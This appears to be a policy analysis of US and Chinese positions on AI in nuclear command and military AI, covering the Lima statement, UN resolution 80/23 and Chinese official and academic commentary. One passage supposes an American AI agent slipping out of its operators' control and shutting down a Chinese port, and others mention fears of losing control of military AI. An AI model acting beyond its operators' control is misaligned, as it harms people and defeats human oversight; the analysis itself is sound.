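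The sceptic's argument is stronger for the United States than for China. Saalman notes that before Lima, Chinese documents did not specify which weapon systems the principle applied to, so she treats the statement as an advance. Beijing gave up some ambiguity but probably no weapon or plan, so the sceptic is likely right about the military substance.

A common argument for the statement, which has some merit, is that it gives others a standard to which they can hold the two presidents. If American intelligence learned that the People's Liberation Army was testing a launch system that needed no human order, Washington could quote China's own words to Beijing and to third countries. An officer in either country could also cite the statement to oppose a contractor's proposal. Other states have begun to use it in this way. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of it in a resolution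 and urged "other similar explicit declarations".

A standard is less useful if nobody can tell when a government breaks it. An American satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a person or a program would send the launch order. The reply therefore works well for policies that governments announce but poorly for software they hide. It also doesn't address early warning or targeting, where a government could automate a great deal without contradicting the Lima statement.

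### Its standing under Trump

The clearest sign that American policy survived the change of president was Cotton's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025. He repeated the promise of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost word for word, including the part about informing and executing the president's decisions, and added that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Saalman regards the Lima statement as consistent with this testimony unless it is rescinded.

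Cotton was a serving commander restating a policy he had inherited, so his statement does not show that Trump had adopted it. The Trump administration issued no nuclear posture review of its own in 2025. Saalman found that, as of February 2026, the administration had not explicitly overturned the 2022 wording, but she thought it unclear whether the wording still applied.

She also points to a general loosening of AI rules. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts competitiveness first. Both are weak evidence about who may launch a nuclear weapon. The nuclear parts of Biden's order dealt with AI that could help someone build a weapon, a danger the action plan also mentions, so a president could drop every safeguard against such misuse and still insist on giving launch orders himself.

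The principle has had support from both parties in Congress. In spring 2023, members of the House and the Senate introduced a bill to deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". This support does not bind Trump, but it suggests that the idea was never just a Biden administration project.

The administration also passed up a chance to cite the statement on 3 November 2025, almost a year after Lima, when its delegate explained the American votes on nuclear questions to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The delegate affirmed a commitment to preventing nuclear war and criticised China for building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely", but did not mention AI or the Lima statement, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The Shenzhen understanding,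 which came a year later, would extend the principle of human control to military decisions more widely, but it rests on spoken remarks by American officials.

China's wording has also become vaguer. In a white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025, it called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Saalman reads this as a return to the broader formula that Beijing used before Lima. The white paper does not withdraw anything, and nuclear weapons could well be among the "relevant" systems, but Beijing can decide which systems count. The paper also lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities that China is building for its nuclear forces. Pressure to automate usually comes from the need to respond faster, so this would have been a natural place to repeat the nuclear wording.

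Neither government appears to have disowned the Lima statement or done much to maintain it. Each has returned to its own national wording. The American wording is stronger than the Lima statement, while recent Chinese wording is less specific.

### The United Nations votes and other forums

On 30 October 2025, Mexico presented a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, transcript). The final text, General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over those systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The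 resolution goes well beyond the Lima statement because it covers the whole command system, not only the final decision.

The committee passed the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations press release lists the United States among the nine opponents, along with Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea, but not China. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China among the abstainers, with India and Pakistan. Neither country therefore voted for the resolution, which cites their Lima statement.

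Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote as consistent with the Trump administration's general outlook on AI. That outlook may partly explain the vote, but it can't be the whole reason, because Britain and France voted the same way. The resolution quotes their long-standing policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is a wider form of the principle than the one agreed in Lima. More likely, they and the United States disliked having the Assembly make demands about their command systems. The American delegate referred colleagues to a joint explanation that France had given on behalf of the three countries for several of the nuclear resolutions.

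Other states had milder complaints. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and the opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what human control of nuclear weapons specifically requires. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that the nuclear powers had "elected to turn their back" even after Mexico softened the draft.

China's abstention resembles its behaviour at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both countries endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the document from the second, dated 11 September 2024, which emphasises human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi affirmed that principle with Biden two months later, which suggests that Beijing objected less to the principle than to other parts of the text. The third summit met in A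 Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported. An agreed outcome could have included the Lima wording and given it a much wider audience. In October 2026, China voted against Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, while the United States abstained.

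Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command back on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026. On 19 October India's representative told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained the year before. Its wording is close to the Lima statement's and equally narrow, which makes it easy for a nuclear-armed state to accept.

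### Evidence of AI in nuclear-related systems

The importance of the narrow wording depends on where the two countries are putting AI. Saalman's survey is a good starting point, but it mixes systems that contain AI with systems that might. Its summary also makes firmer claims than its chapters. In the summary, AI-related functions are already part of China's DF-26 missile and H-6N bomber, while in the detailed chapter AI "would" improve the missile's precision and the bomber "may" have some AI. The table sorts her main examples by the strength of the evidence.

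| Country | System or activity | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Design, production and monitoring of nuclear warheads | Strong: a published strategy of the National Nuclear Security Administration, released in March 2024, and its own accounts of AI in use |
| United States | OpenAI models at the national laboratories | Strong for the plan: OpenAI announced access for up to 15,000 scientists in January 2025, including work on nuclear weapons security |
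| United States | Nuclear command and control | Stated intention: Cotton's testimony of March 2025 |
| United States | B-52 bomber | Moderate: drones that inspect its surface, and a 2023 plan for pods with AI-driven sensors |
| United States | Minuteman III and Trident II missiles | None: automated guidance, but no reported AI |
| China | Research at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons | Strong for research: published papers on neural networks and simulation |
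| China | Tracking of hypersonic missiles | Moderate: press reports of work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy |
| China | Combining data from several radars | Moderate: reported development at a state missile company since 2015 |
| China | DF-26 missile, H-6N bomber | Inference from what AI could add |
| China | JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles | None: they do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI |

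None of these examples involves a machine with authority to launch. The strongest evidence is for uses in laboratories and maintenance, where a mistake would be serious but would not start a war in minutes. The Chinese work on radar and missile tracking is closer to a launch decision, because a warning system could use it to judge whether an attack is under way. It is not known whether China has put it into its warning network.

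It is easy to read too much into several other items in the survey. In 2020 a Chinese military branch reportedly ordered an AI "early warning" platform, but it was meant to detect cyber threats, not missiles. Saalman also finds nuclear significance in an AI-piloted American test aircraft, partly because engineers had once used it to test technology for another fighter, which connects it only very weakly to a nuclear mission.

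Cotton's testimony is more informative than any of these. He said that Strategic Command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting it in the architecture of nuclear systems. So in March 2025 the head of the nuclear forces wanted AI in that architecture and thought it was not yet fully adopted there.

China offers no comparable testimony, so its programme may be larger than it looks. SIPRI (2025) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI to make better and faster decisions. It would be surprising if China were an exception. Chinese specialists have considered the uses. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance,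 warned in 2025 that nobody can fully see how an AI-enabled nuclear control system reaches its conclusions, which would make leaders doubt it in an emergency.

Both could be right, because a program that spots real attacks more often may still leave a president unable to judge whether a particular alarm is real. If AI saves his staff five minutes in preparing the options, the Lima statement allows them either to give him those minutes to question the warning or to ask him to decide five minutes sooner.

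## What Chinese officials say about the US military's adoption of AI

The Lima statement left both armed forces free to use AI for almost anything except deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Since 2025, the US defence department has used that freedom in a push to field AI quickly across the armed forces. Chinese officials have publicly criticised the push, sometimes harshly. Most of their arguments go back to positions China took in 2021, and several would also apply to China's own armed forces.

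### The adoption push

The Pentagon set out an AI strategy in a memorandum in January 2026. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare.

American forces then used AI heavily in the war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The same source describes a system designed to cut the time needed for targeting decisions from days to seconds. *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (Howard, 2026) reports that one American strike hit a school in Minab because of outdated data.

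On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is to build drones and robotic systems and supply them to all the armed forces. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

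### The white paper of November 2025

Beijing set out its general position before the war with Iran, in the State Council Information Office's white paper of 27 November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. One chapter is titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) finds that Beijing has widened its arms control agenda to include outer space, cyberspace and AI. She also finds that it now presents itself as a country that shapes the rules and contests American behaviour more forcefully.

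The white paper is vaguer about human control than the Lima statement. But it carries the authority of the State Council, China's cabinet, so it is a better guide to settled policy than a spokesperson's comments on current events.

### The spokespeople in March 2026

Two Chinese ministries commented on the US military's adoption of AI within about ten days. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs commented first, posting *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) on 3 March. A reporter from Shenzhen TV, a Chinese state broadcaster, had asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks to find flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the United States had "long been the leading source of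 instability in cyberspace" and accused it of carrying out cyberattacks. Beijing has complained about American hacking for years, and only the reference to AI was new.

The defence ministry went further on 11 March, when its spokesperson, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the use of AI tools in American operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's bilingual transcript doesn't name the reporter or the outlet, so the ministry may have picked the subject itself.

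Jiang warned that a military could pursue AI without restriction, use it to violate other countries' sovereignty, let it influence decisions about war too much, or let algorithms decide who lives and who dies. He said this would erode ethics and accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology, as in the American film *The Terminator*. The *Terminator* comparison made headlines abroad. Jiang mentioned the United States only in reference to the film, but the question he was answering left little doubt that he meant the United States.

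The Chinese and English versions of his answer differ in ways that matter for anyone who wants to hold Beijing to it.

| Point | Chinese text, translated literally | Ministry's English text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is unrestricted | Pushing forward the militarisation of AI | "Application of AI by the military" |
| What China opposes | Seeking "absolute military hegemony" | Pursuing "absolute military dominance" |
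| Role of humans | Humans must take the lead in military uses of AI | "Human primacy", and "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" |

The Chinese text is harsher about the United States, since "hegemony" is Beijing's standard accusation against Washington. It also lacks the clause on weapon systems that makes the English text stricter about weapons. Xinhua, the state news agency, put that clause in the first sentence of its English report, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), so foreign readers saw a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did.

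The difference between the translation and the Chinese is probably not meant to deceive. China has used nearly the same clause in Chinese in a submission to the United Nations, so a translator may have used a stock phrase. But the literal Chinese sets a weaker requirement than the translation. A commander who sets an operation's aims and leaves the choice of targets to software could claim to be "taking the lead".

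Jiang objected to AI "excessively" influencing decisions about war, but he did not indicate how much influence would be excessive. The word is equally vague in Chinese and English. If a program proposed 50 targets and an officer approved all of them in ten minutes, American officials would say that the officer decided, but it is unclear under Jiang's standard whether AI had too much influence. The standard would also leave Chinese commanders free to use their own decision-support systems.

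### The state security minister's articles

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on 15 April in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal. In the passages translated in Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), Chen cited the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran as proof of the technology's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation. He also wanted China's national security work to move from reacting towards early warning, rapid response and "proactive shaping". Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, concluded that the war was making Beijing feel more urgency about military AI, energy supplies and technological self-reliance.

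Chen returned to the subject on 13 September in an article in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, which lists six risks that AI poses to China. The sixth is that AI is "fundamentally changing the form of military struggle". According to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao that quotes the Chinese text, Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the war with Iran, where he said militaries had used AI to fuse intelligence, assist decisions, identify targets, support combat and shape perceptions. He wrote that AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

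Chen did not call for restraint or mention human control in this passage. Jiang had treated the American use of AI in Iran as a moral danger, but Chen drew a lesson from it about what wins wars. The remedies that Zaobao reports include more research on chips and core software, better monitoring of risks, and new laws, but no limits on weapons. The article is weak evidence of what the armed forces plan, because Chen's ministry deals with spies and subversion and does not command troops. It is better evidence of how senior officials talk to each other about the war, because he wrote it in Chinese for officials in China.

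China Daily's English-language article, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), is milder. It reduces the military passage to a sentence about algorithms helping to determine the accuracy of strikes and omits the Iran example.

Chen put political security first in his article, which is not mainly about war. He warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours. According to a longer extract in Chinese, he also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks in which AI fights AI. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI, and found that Chen saw them mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between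 states.

When Hegseth announced the new command at the end of September, the first Chinese response was subdued. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) is a short factual report with no comment from a Chinese official. It cites an American newspaper's report that the Pentagon has requested 74 billion dollars for drones and defences against them. The announcement came within days of the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, which may explain the restraint, though a single news item is weak evidence.

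### How much of this is new

Chinese officials repeatedly say that the United States seeks absolute military advantage, that machines must not make life-and-death decisions, and that the United Nations should lead on rules. All three claims have roots in a position paper on military AI that China (2021) issued that December and submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In it, China called for responsible development, human oversight, respect for international law and the prevention of arms races.

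In October 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* asked countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", and asked major countries in particular to be prudent with military AI. China drew on the initiative in *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, its 2025 submission to the United Nations on the opportunities and risks of military AI.

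| Claim | Position paper, 2021 | UN submission, 2025 | Jiang, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military advantage | States should not seek absolute advantage | Major countries should not use AI to seek absolute advantage or harm others' reasonable security interests | China opposes the pursuit of "absolute military hegemony" |
| Human control | Relevant weapon systems stay under human control | The same, and humans always bear final responsibility | Humans take the lead, and algorithms must not hold the power of life and death |
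| United Nations | Addressed to a UN-backed treaty conference | Support for multilateralism and the United Nations | The United Nations at the core of AI governance |

Jiang was mostly restating an old position. Even his objection to using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty was in the 2021 paper. In 2021, China was warning about what a major power might do with AI. By March 2026, American forces had used AI in two military operations and the Pentagon had blacklisted a company that refused to drop its restrictions, so Jiang could use the same principle to accuse the United States.

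His worry about AI influencing decisions about war seems to be new. The earlier texts concentrate on weapon systems and who is responsible for them, not on the advice commanders get. The two governments may have the most to discuss here, because both are interested in software that advises commanders, while neither says it wants machines to launch weapons on their own. If Chinese officials took their own objection seriously, they could ask Washington how American officers check an AI recommendation before approving a strike, though they would have to expect the same question about China.

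The appeal to the United Nations is the least persuasive of the three claims. China has an obvious interest in a forum where the United States can't set the agenda alone and where many developing countries share its dislike of technology controls. When the General Assembly took the lead with its resolution on nuclear command systems, China abstained. The United Nations' own specialists do not treat UN and bilateral talks as alternatives. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reported that in July 2026 the head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research urged the two countries to talk about military AI while global rules were stalled.

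### China's own use of military AI

China is trying to do much of what it criticises. In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) describe a rapid push to build AI into the PLA's modernisation. Their research centre at Georgetown University also studied thousands of public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA tells companies and institutes what it would like to buy.

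These requests are good evidence of the PLA's intent but weaker evidence of its capability, because suppliers may fail to build what it asks for and the most secret projects are unlikely to appear in public notices. But they show that the PLA was trying to buy AI well before Hegseth's memorandum, so its programme cannot be just a reaction to the American one.

More recent orders from China's leadership are harder to document. OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026) reports that Xi has directed the PLA to intensify its use of AI and unmanned systems, with the aim of an "intelligent military system" by 2027. The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so its wording and the 2027 deadline need a better source, but the general direction fits everything else that is known.

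Chinese military writers have openly described a race for years. Yuan (2026) cites a September 2022 article from *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, with a headline about an accelerating competition to seize the "commanding heights" of future warfare. Jiang condemned the unrestricted militarisation of AI, but the armed forces he represents had long been writing about how to win the race. These positions are compatible if Jiang objected only to militarisation without restrictions, which leaves open what restrictions the PLA accepts.

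According to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, *PLA Daily* has promised for years that machines may sort sensor data, draft options and shorten the time between observation and action, but that final authority and responsibility belong to the human commander. Lim doubts the promise will hold under Xi.

Even if *PLA Daily*'s standard holds, it permits nearly everything that American forces are reported to have done in Iran. A program that sifts intelligence, proposes targets and reduces days of staff work to seconds is drafting options and saving time. If an American officer approved each strike, the process would meet that standard. Jiang would need evidence that algorithms made the decisions, or that officers approved them without thinking. His statement offers none, although the second worry is reasonable, because a person may have approved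 the strike on the school in Minab using data that nobody had updated.

The other weak point in China's position is its narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes anything with an off switch. For example, a PLA officer could draw a box on a map of the Taiwan Strait and send in a swarm of drones to attack any boat inside it that looks military. China's definition would not cover the swarm, because the officer supervises it and can recall it. But the software would pick the boats, so by Jiang's standard an algorithm would hold the power of life and death over every crew in the box.

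A government can condemn a practice in general and still keep a specific weapon if it defines the practice narrowly enough. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" also leaves much to the officer in charge, but the Pentagon has published its directive, so critics can read and dispute it. The PLA is not known to have published anything comparable.

China's record on international texts is no more consistent, since it endorsed the first REAIM summit's document but not the second's.

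### Whether Beijing's caution is tactical

The question from Shenzhen TV in March included the American side of the argument, quoting an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's position who called the planned reconnaissance "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". If that is right, Beijing's calls for restraint are tactical, meant mainly to give its own forces time to catch up with the United States.

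An anonymous remark about one cyber programme can't establish the charge, but the Chinese record gives it some support. The demand that nobody seek "absolute military advantage" constrains the country that might have it and barely affects one that doesn't. Beijing also criticises American operations while keeping quiet about its own procurement. Chen's September article suggests that at least one senior official saw the war with Iran as a reason to move faster.

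Chinese officials respond with accusations of their own. Mao said the United States was the real source of instability. Chen, without naming Washington, wrote that countries with a lead in AI invoke "national security" to restrict technology exports, monopolise standards and hold others back. So each government suspects the other of using safety as a cover for staying ahead or catching up. Beijing can also say that it never promised not to develop military AI. In its UN submission, it asked major countries not to seek absolute advantage "while developing legitimate defence capabilities", and by that standard a Chinese drone programme is not hypocritical. However, Beijing decides for itself which capabilities are legitimate, which weakens this defence.

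China's caution seems to be more than a tactic. China took its position in 2021, years before Hegseth's push, and has changed it little since. *PLA Daily* also tells Chinese officers, in Chinese, that commanders must keep the final say, which is unlikely to be an attempt to mislead Washington. The party has its own reason to be cautious, because any weapon that acted without orders, nuclear or not, would weaken Xi's hold on the armed forces.

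Beijing probably believes that commanders should stay in charge, but its choices of whom to criticise and how to define a forbidden weapon are probably tactical. If Chinese negotiators only wanted to slow the United States down, they would use the AI talks to press for a declaration against "absolute advantage" and would refuse to discuss the PLA's procedures. If they also worry about losing control of their own systems, they have a reason to explain what Jiang meant by "excessive" influence and how a Chinese commander is supposed to notice it.

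## How Chinese analysts explain the US push and what they advise

Chinese officials mostly condemn the US push to adopt military AI. Analysts at universities and think tanks also ask why the United States is in such a hurry and how China should respond. Some think Washington wants dominance. Others think it fears losing its lead to China, or attribute the push to technology firms and American domestic politics. Another group focuses on the dangers both countries face. Analysts' advice tends to depend on how they explain the push, since those who believe Washington seeks dominance have little reason to recommend restraint.

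Nearly all the civilian authors work at state universities, and several received public funding for their research. They publish within the limits the government sets, but they don't speak for it.

### A search for dominance

*美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, 2025) makes the most detailed case that Washington wants dominance. Ding works at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang at Fudan University. Shanghai's social science fund supported the research, and the article appeared in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank attached to the city government.

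They argue that the United States is putting AI into its weapons and letting it spread from conventional to nuclear forces to preserve its military superiority and "hegemony". Their evidence includes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by analysing drone video, and American experiments in predicting the movements of submarines and missiles that may carry nuclear warheads. Like Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng in 2018, they fear that AI will help the United States find China's mobile launchers. If AI also improved American missile defences, they reason, a first strike would look more attractive to Washington. China would then have to strengthen its own forces, and the United States would respond.

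The fear about retaliation is reasonable. The argument is weaker where Ding and Jiang infer Washington's motive from what it builds, because a country that feared attack would also want better sensors and faster analysis. There is other evidence for that motive, though, since the Department of War (2026) headed its January AI strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Some of their examples are unconvincing. They count the upgrade of a system that transmits nuclear orders as a case of AI entering nuclear command, but the upgrade they describe is new data storage and memory.

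They also write that better warning and command systems in China would make a crisis more stable, because its leaders would have more time to decide and would make fewer mistakes. But they treat similar American improvements as a threat. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first might justify this difference, but an American planner who saw a faster Chinese command system could hardly rely on that promise.

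The analysts first advise China to match the United States by developing better chips and algorithms, new military theory and more capable unmanned forces. They also want China to promote global rules on military AI and look for areas of cooperation with Washington.

This view predates the adoption push. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, wrote in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* that Washington was adapting its military strategy to AI to win a great-power competition. They advised China to watch closely and prepare. Hegseth's programme later gave better evidence to those who already held this suspicion.

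China's defence spending is moving in the direction these scholars recommend. On 10 March 2026, a spokesman for the military delegation to China's legislature named "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into weapons and command, as a defence spending priority for the first time. The military commentator Zhang Junshe told Global Times, in *国防支出首提“智能化”* (2026), that this work had only just begun. There is no sign that the scholars influenced the budget, and Xi had set intelligentization as a goal years earlier.

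### Fear of losing the lead

Three research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, argue in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that Washington wants to keep its dominance and stop China from catching up, but doesn't want to give up the Chinese market.

The analysts' main example is the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but it required a share of the revenue and routed the chips through the United States for testing. The analysts see this as a compromise that lets American firms earn money without giving China a dependable source of computing power. They also cite a public ranking in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. They think Washington worries most that China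 might be first to use AI cheaply throughout its economy, even if American companies still build the most powerful model.

Global Times made the argument more bluntly in a July commentary summarised by Asia Times (2026). The commentary called American "panic" understandable and argued that Washington no longer expects to knock China out of the race, so it is trying to keep its lead for as long as possible.

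Almost all of this evidence concerns commercial models and chips. It may explain export controls, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon rushed to use AI in targeting because Chinese chatbots had improved. Project Maven was under way long before American laboratories worried about Chinese models. Zhang, Yu and Li also report that private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States than in China and that the gap is growing, which does little to suggest that China is about to overtake the United States.

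The analysts advise treating chips as the most practical test of whether Washington is sincere about dialogue. They expect phased talks on specific technical issues rather than a broad lifting of chip controls. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access and should keep developing its own supply of computing power.

These analysts accuse Washington of using the talks to gain time, and none of them openly advises Beijing to do the same. But if they are right that China is closing the gap, delay would suit Beijing too, and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to accept limits before their position improved.

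### Technology firms and American politics

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), by Zhang Aoran, describes a domestic contest between US AI companies, the Pentagon and Congress over who sets the limits on military AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. Zhang points out that a military with several suppliers can ignore the conditions of any one of them. Google's agreement reportedly permits use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over operations.

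The administration asked to raise the budget of one Pentagon group working on autonomous weapons from $225 million to $55 billion. At a congressional hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said that policy was lagging, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, agreed that the rules on autonomous weapons needed updating.

Zhang discusses the strike on the school in Minab at some length but declines to blame it on AI, because the public record doesn't show that a model or Maven caused it. The defence ministry's Jiang Bin was much less precise in his March remarks.

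*Drawing the Line* explains how AI gets into the armed forces better than it explains why the Pentagon wants it there so quickly. Its main example also shows the government pressuring a company, since the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions. The claim that Silicon Valley is driving the push would need other evidence.

Zhang recommends that the US military keep better records of every high-risk use of AI. These should cover the version of the model and its safety settings, the source and date of the data, the system's output and stated confidence, the human review, and the commander's authorisation with the legal advice behind it. If such records had existed for the Minab strike, investigators could have checked whether a program ranked the school as a target and how long an officer looked at the recommendation. The same records could be demanded of China's military, since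 nothing in the list is specific to the United States.

In *从技术到权力* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan, and Wang Yibo argue that Trump himself is the main driver of the US push. They say his predecessors treated AI as a tool for American development, while he treats it as a form of national power and a way to display his own. He has brought people from the industry into government and made companies carry out national strategy. In their reading, he punished Anthropic because its refusal challenged his authority.

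Cai and Wang use the same "power logic" to explain why Trump removed rules on AI companies and why he later became interested in government review of new models, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed unusual skill at hacking. Because this theory fits both loosening and tightening, it gives Beijing little help in predicting what Trump will do next. Cai and Wang recommend the familiar course of technological independence, a leading role in setting global rules, and closer cooperation with developing countries.

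Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong whom Asia Times quoted in July, called Trump's interest in AI talks a tactic for the midterm elections in early November. Chen expected the talks to produce a few toothless clauses and no relief from export controls. Chen also expected Washington's policy of containment to become more obvious after the vote.

The results are mixed. Washington further restricted Chinese access to AI chips in November and has not broadly eased its restrictions. But Trump met Xi more than two weeks after the election, and American officials then announced the Shenzhen understanding. If the talks had been only a campaign tactic, Trump could have dropped them by then.

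### A risk both countries run

Qi Haotian of Peking University makes the best case for shared risk in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The collection's publisher, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so it is fairly close to the government.

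Qi treats the American push as part of a cycle in which each country fears falling behind, sees the other's deployments as pressure and adds its own. Qi says the two could "win the race but lose security". In an ordinary security dilemma, states that only want to be safe frighten each other by arming. Qi thinks this case is worse because both countries also want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour, so reassurance alone would not stop them.

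Qi argues that the danger grows with the level of command. A faster drone may cause only a local accident, but software that combines intelligence and directs fire across a whole theatre could turn a small clash into a battle. At the strategic level, Qi notes that AI enters nuclear decisions at many points between the sensor and the leader, so asking who controls the launch button is not enough.

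Agreement is difficult even when both sides face the same danger. Qi concedes that recognising a common risk will not by itself stop a cycle of suspicion. The essay also finds American and Chinese principles compatible "in spirit". The two governments do use similar phrases, such as "responsible" use, but both leave themselves wide freedom in applying them.

Qi responds by proposing a limited channel between the two governments. Officials would use it to establish whether an apparent AI malfunction was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had faked it, but not to settle a crisis or assign blame. Qi suggests a short template covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, confidence about who was responsible, signs of deception and steps to contain the damage. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese port, for example, Washington could report when it lost control of the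 agent and what it had shut down, without handing over the model.

In the same collection, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, is more cautious about military matters and advises the governments to build on the Lima statement rather than rush into detailed military talks. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt its principle and extend it to other strategic weapons, starting with unofficial discussions about definitions. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and would look for red lines at particular steps in the decision.

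Qi and Sun come closest to asking for equal limits on both countries. Qi would accept, at first, a joint principle that armed forces may use AI weapons only under certain conditions, even without a way to test compliance. Ding and Jiang explain that a test would be hard to design because companies update the software constantly and an inspector with full access might still not understand how it works. For now, equal limits would therefore depend on both countries keeping their promises.

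### Why "guardrails" arouse suspicion

Sceptics base much of their argument on remarks Bessent made around the Beijing summit in May. According to Zhang, Yu and Li at Fudan University, he said the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. He also wanted to put American practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Zhang, Yu and Li read this as an attempt to write global rules while the United States still leads. Chen Xia goes further and thinks Washington wants rules that would keep other countries permanently at a disadvantage.

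The suspicion is more convincing for limits on access to models than for a duty to report accidents, which takes no technology away from either side. Bessent spoke of keeping advanced models away from "non-state actors". Many Chinese companies publish models that anyone, including criminals, can download, so a strict rule on access would hurt those companies more than American firms that sell access to models on their own servers.

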